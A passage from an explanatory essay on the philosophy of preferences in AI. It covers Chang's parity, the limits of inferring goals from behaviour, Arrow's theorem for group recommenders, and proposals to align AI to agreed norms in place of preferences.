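3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers are not equally good, because if they were, the higher salary would have put law ahead.

Someone may judge that neither law nor another career is better than the other, and that a slightly higher salary in law would not make law the better choice. No utility function can reproduce these judgements. If both careers get 70 points and the higher salary adds a tenth of a point, law scores higher, by 70.1 to 70. Howard Raiffa, who later co-developed multi-attribute utility theory, gave an early version of this argument that concerned preferences.

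Law and music have no common unit, but that is only part of the trouble. Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that people can rank things in order of importance without being able to measure the differences between them. The small-improvement argument applies to cases where even the order is missing.

A program can allow for such cases by using more than one set of weights. Flat A, which was cheap, central and noisy, scored 9 − 7q when quiet had a weight of q, and the even cheaper flat C scored 7 − 2q. Suppose the program accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.5 and ranks one flat above another only if it scores higher throughout that range. A scores 6.9 to C's 6.4 when q is 0.3, but C scores 6.0 to A's 5.5 when q is 0.5, so neither ranks above the other. If A's location score rises from 9 to 9.2, the new A scores higher than the old one at every weight but still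 lower than C when q is 0.5, so the new A and C remain unranked. The two careers followed the same pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this general kind, including conditional preference networks, because they can leave some pairs of options unranked.

The program's output still doesn't show the flat-hunter what the missing ranking means. Some philosophers would say that A and C are incomparable. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that people can compare such options, but that the result need not be "better", "worse" or "equally good". In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls two options "on a par" when each is better in some respects and neither is at least as good as the other overall, but they are in the same neighbourhood of value.

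Chang's argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small difference in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The argument is weak where it moves from one small difference to many. Similar reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a person bald.

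Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports how Chang applied these ideas to AI in February 2025. She argued that designers make two mistakes about values. They use measurable stand-ins for them, such as a job applicant's resemblance to existing staff, and they assume that any two options must either be equal or have one better than the other. To address the second mistake, she proposed that machines recognise hard choices and pass them to people. A person can then commit to one option, which in her view gives them a new reason to prefer it. For example, someone makes Harry the best partner for them by committing to a life with him, not by drifting into a relationship. A machine might predict the commitment perfectly, but its values would no longer match the person's if the person never made it.

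The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build parity into software. In recruitment, a program would apply written criteria, and if two candidates were on a par, it would ask the hiring committee which values mattered most. The committee's answer would decide between the two and change how the program ranked later candidates. The project used simplified "toy" models, so it offers a design but no evidence yet that committees would choose better. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang argued that ethics, law and economics all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

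Her critics have a simpler explanation, that hard choices are cases of uncertainty. In their view, one career would be better, but nobody knows which. This explains the small-improvement argument well. If you don't know which of two strangers in different rooms is taller, and one puts on thicker shoes, you know he is taller than he was but not whether he is taller than the other. In the same way, a higher salary improves the legal career without settling how it compares with music.

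Chang replies that if hard choices were a matter of uncertainty, it would be permissible to settle them by flipping a coin, and that this is never a proper way to settle one. That seems right for choosing a career, but in Cheng's account of her talk, hard choices include choosing between cereal and a doughnut, and few people would object to flipping a coin for that. People may be reluctant to flip a coin over a career because the stakes are high and they hope to learn more, and both reasons fit the uncertainty view.

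Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that the grammar of words such as "better" requires that, of any two things that can be good to some degree, one is at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) rejects some of these arguments, which assume that anything good is better than anything that isn't.

A recommender can work without a full answer to this, because even if one flat is in fact better, the flat-hunter may have no preference for the program to record. Li describes a study of two experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that incomplete preferences occur. On either view, the program should show both flats and explain how they differ. If the problem is uncertainty, it can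 then offer more information, or predict the flat-hunter's choice and act on the prediction, but if Chang is right, it has to wait for the flat-hunter to choose.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Every evening, Omar's app offers him a science report and a celebrity story, and he opens the celebrity story. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| What Omar wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| **Celebrity news** | He picks what he wants |
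| **Science** | He always picks the opposite of what he wants |
| **Neither in particular** | He opens celebrity stories whatever he wants |
| **Science** | He picks what he wants, except when he is tired |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer who knows only a person's behaviour can't rule out any goal the person might have. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores actions by how far they serve the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

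Watching Omar for longer wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. If he reads science in the mornings, the first explanation becomes "he wants science in the mornings and celebrity news in the evenings", and the second can change to match. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the ambiguity remains even though the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, the first three rows are simple, because each requires little more than a description of what Omar does. The last row is longer because it also has to specify which of his choices are mistakes. It also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which he wants the reverse and pursues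 it in the reverse way, because putting a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner takes hardly any code. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the results hold for any reasonable language, but nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

So a program has to start with an assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. The usual one, as in the Bradley-Terry model, is that choices are partly random but favour the better option:

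P(option) ∝ e^(β × utility)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best. If Omar opens the celebrity story nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the formula gives:

β × (utility of celebrity news − utility of science) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The data determine only the product of β and the difference in value between the two stories. If β is 1, celebrity news is worth 2.2 more than science. If β is 2, it is worth 1.1 more. If β is −1, meaning that Omar tends to choose what he likes less, science is worth 2.2 more. If the program assumes that β is positive, it can infer which story he prefers, but it must assume a particular value of β to infer by how much.

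This assumption treats every regular mistake as a preference. If Omar wants science but is tired every evening, the program will infer with high confidence that he wants celebrity news. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time and attention. A program could then give more weight to choices Omar made after some thought, and treat fewer of his tired clicks as evidence of what he wants. They think this may avoid the problem that simplicity could not solve. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful about the related idea of explaining biases as behaviour that was sensible in the environment where humans evolved, partly because people don't necessarily want what evolution selected for.

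The program could also ask Omar what he wants, which most people would try first, but it would then have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Answering a question is also behaviour, and a person who always did the opposite of what he wanted would presumably answer wrongly too. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative because observation alone can't supply them.

One objection to the theorem is that nobody believes the second explanation of Omar's evenings, and that science works well even though endless absurd theories fit its data. People do understand one another's goals, often with little evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and take this as a sign that humans share many of the necessary assumptions, so the theorem is no reason to stop inferring goals from behaviour. But ruling out absurd explanations still leaves a choice between the first row and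 the last, on which sensible people disagree. In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, the modellers made that choice by counting only the reflective self's benefit. They had to decide this themselves, because click records could not have shown whose benefit should count.

### Rankings for a group

Three friends want a film for the evening, and each gives the recommender a complete ranking.

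| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | Comedy | Thriller | Documentary |
| **Jack** | Thriller | Documentary | Comedy |
| **Kofi** | Documentary | Comedy | Thriller |

Ines and Kofi prefer the comedy to the thriller. Ines and Jack prefer the thriller to the documentary. Jack and Kofi prefer the documentary to the comedy. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and these majorities form a cycle, although none of the friends has circular preferences. If the program compares two films and then compares the winner with the third, the film it leaves until last always wins.

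In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule can't remove every difficulty of this kind. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over at least three options, into a ranking for the group. Both the people's rankings and the group's must be complete and transitive, though they may include ties. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

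- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

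Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every set of rankings, but a method can still work for most of them. If each friend had picked one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a cycle would have been about 6% (12 of 216 combinations). A group recommender can also drop one of Arrow's conditions, though dropping any of them has a drawback.

A recommender choosing a film for three friends can restrict the question to a single feature, such as length. If the friends disagree only about length, with favourites of 90, 120 and 150 minutes, and each likes a film less the further it is from their favourite length, then a majority prefers 120 minutes to any other length. This works because the options lie along a single line, which they often don't when films also differ in genre and language.

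Alternatively, the recommender can give up independence. The Borda count gives an option points for its place in each ranking, for example 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for third. Suppose three people rank films A, B and C in that order, and two others rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. Without C, which came last with 2 points, A beats B by three votes to two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that chatbot developers use a method equivalent to the Borda count when they combine many raters' comparisons, so an answer that nobody would pick may affect which of two others the system learns to prefer.

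Asking for ratings adds information that Arrow's rankings leave out. Say the friends rate the films from 0 to 10:

| | Comedy | Thriller | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Jack** | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| **Kofi** | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 16 | 24 | 12 |

The thriller wins easily. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, partly supports this method. If each person and the group follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles and share beliefs about what is likely, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and adding up the ratings assumes that Jack's 10 means as much as Kofi's. People can also exaggerate their ratings. If Kofi changes his rating of the comedy to 10 and the thriller to 0, the comedy,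 which he prefers, wins by 20 to 19.

The recommender may not need a complete ranking. It could remove any film that someone vetoes and offer the rest as a shortlist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend vetoes in some cases, such as a copyright holder's objection to a chatbot that copies their stories. They also consider giving the most weight to whoever would suffer most. Vetoes protect people from bad outcomes but, like any other cut-off, can rule out every film.

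For films, taking turns is probably good enough, because each friend decides alone for only one evening and nobody minds much. Most recommenders avoid the problem by giving each person a separate list, but that isn't possible when everyone has to live with the same result, as with rules for which posts a whole town may see.

### Agreed norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that AI developers shouldn't treat satisfying preferences as the goal. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, so a preference is only useful evidence of what matters to someone. In their view, an AI system should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good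 human assistant does.

Their account of a good assistant addresses several of the obstacles above. The assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and stays neutral about which is best. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them, and refuses to harm other people. On this view, developers partly work this way already, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they would personally like.

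For systems that affect many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that each person concerned could accept as fair. They reject a single powerful system that adds up everyone's preferences and maximises the total. Such a system would need impossible amounts of information and computing, and no company or government likely to build it would have a reason to make it impartial. People should find it easier to agree on a few constraints than on a scale that ranks every outcome. For example, drivers who disagree about where to live and how to spend their money can still agree to stop at a red light.

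People may not agree even on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that when a system has little effect on others, each group can run its own. When it does affect others, they suggest that developers could use norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and argue that people have strong reasons to agree at least on minimum safety standards. The first answer is convincing for film recommendations, but the second again requires somebody to infer what people would accept without having asked them.

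Li points out that real negotiation also leaves communities with the work of stating their values, so the result may depend on which of them have the time and organisations to take part. She also cites research with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose preferred rules for AI differed from developers' preferred rules. That is a good reason to consult such groups, but the people a bad rule would harm most may also be the least able to attend the meetings.

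A more basic objection is that norms, like preferences, have to be written down and interpreted by someone. Two readers can apply a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" differently, as with the painkiller question. Developers need definitions and measurements to make the norm more exact, and the resulting formula can again leave something out. Norms also conflict. An assistant that must both respect Omar's wishes and protect his interests needs a way to decide between them when he asks only for celebrity news.

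Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a partial answer, because a norm doesn't have to rank every possible page. Omar's town could agree that the app should carry at least two local stories a day without agreeing on how much a local story is worth compared with celebrity news. Residents can read that rule, check whether the app follows it and argue about changing it. But the app could comply by running two parking notices a day, and residents would then have to agree on what counts as a story.
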